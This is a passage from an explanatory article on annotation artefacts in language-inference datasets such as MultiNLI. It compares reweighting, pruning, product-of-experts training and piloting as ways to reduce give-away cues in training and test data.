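Methods that change the training had little effect when the training data contained no exceptions. Giving less weight to biased examples raised accuracy on the MultiNLI exceptions from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training only on examples for which the model's predictions kept changing raised it to 51.4%. This is a harsh test, since real datasets usually contain some exceptions, but it suggests that changing the training can make better use of exceptions and can't replace them. Reif and Schwartz offer the split as an extra test for existing datasets and don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

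### Choosing by purpose

A repaired test set should have correct labels and as few artefacts as possible. Pruning suits this because it keeps only text whose labels people have already checked, whereas Namjoo and colleagues point out that rewritten items need checking again. However, the pruned test is smaller, and it is clean only with respect to the features the auditor chose. Publishing the full set alongside the pruned one would keep older scores comparable. Product-of-experts training can't repair a test set because it doesn't change the test data.

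When training a model, it is most important to keep the exceptions and add more of them, so that the give-away words appear under every label. Product-of-experts training is worth trying if it is possible to build a biased model that captures the artefact and little else. Whatever the method, the final test data should come from a different source than the added data. Accuracy on the original test may fall slightly even if the repair succeeds, because the model no longer uses clues that still work there.

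A team that is still collecting data can save work by testing a small pilot for artefacts. Han and colleagues' classifier beat guessing by almost 19 points on a dataset of no more than 675 sentences, so a pilot of that size could reveal a strong artefact early enough to change the instructions.
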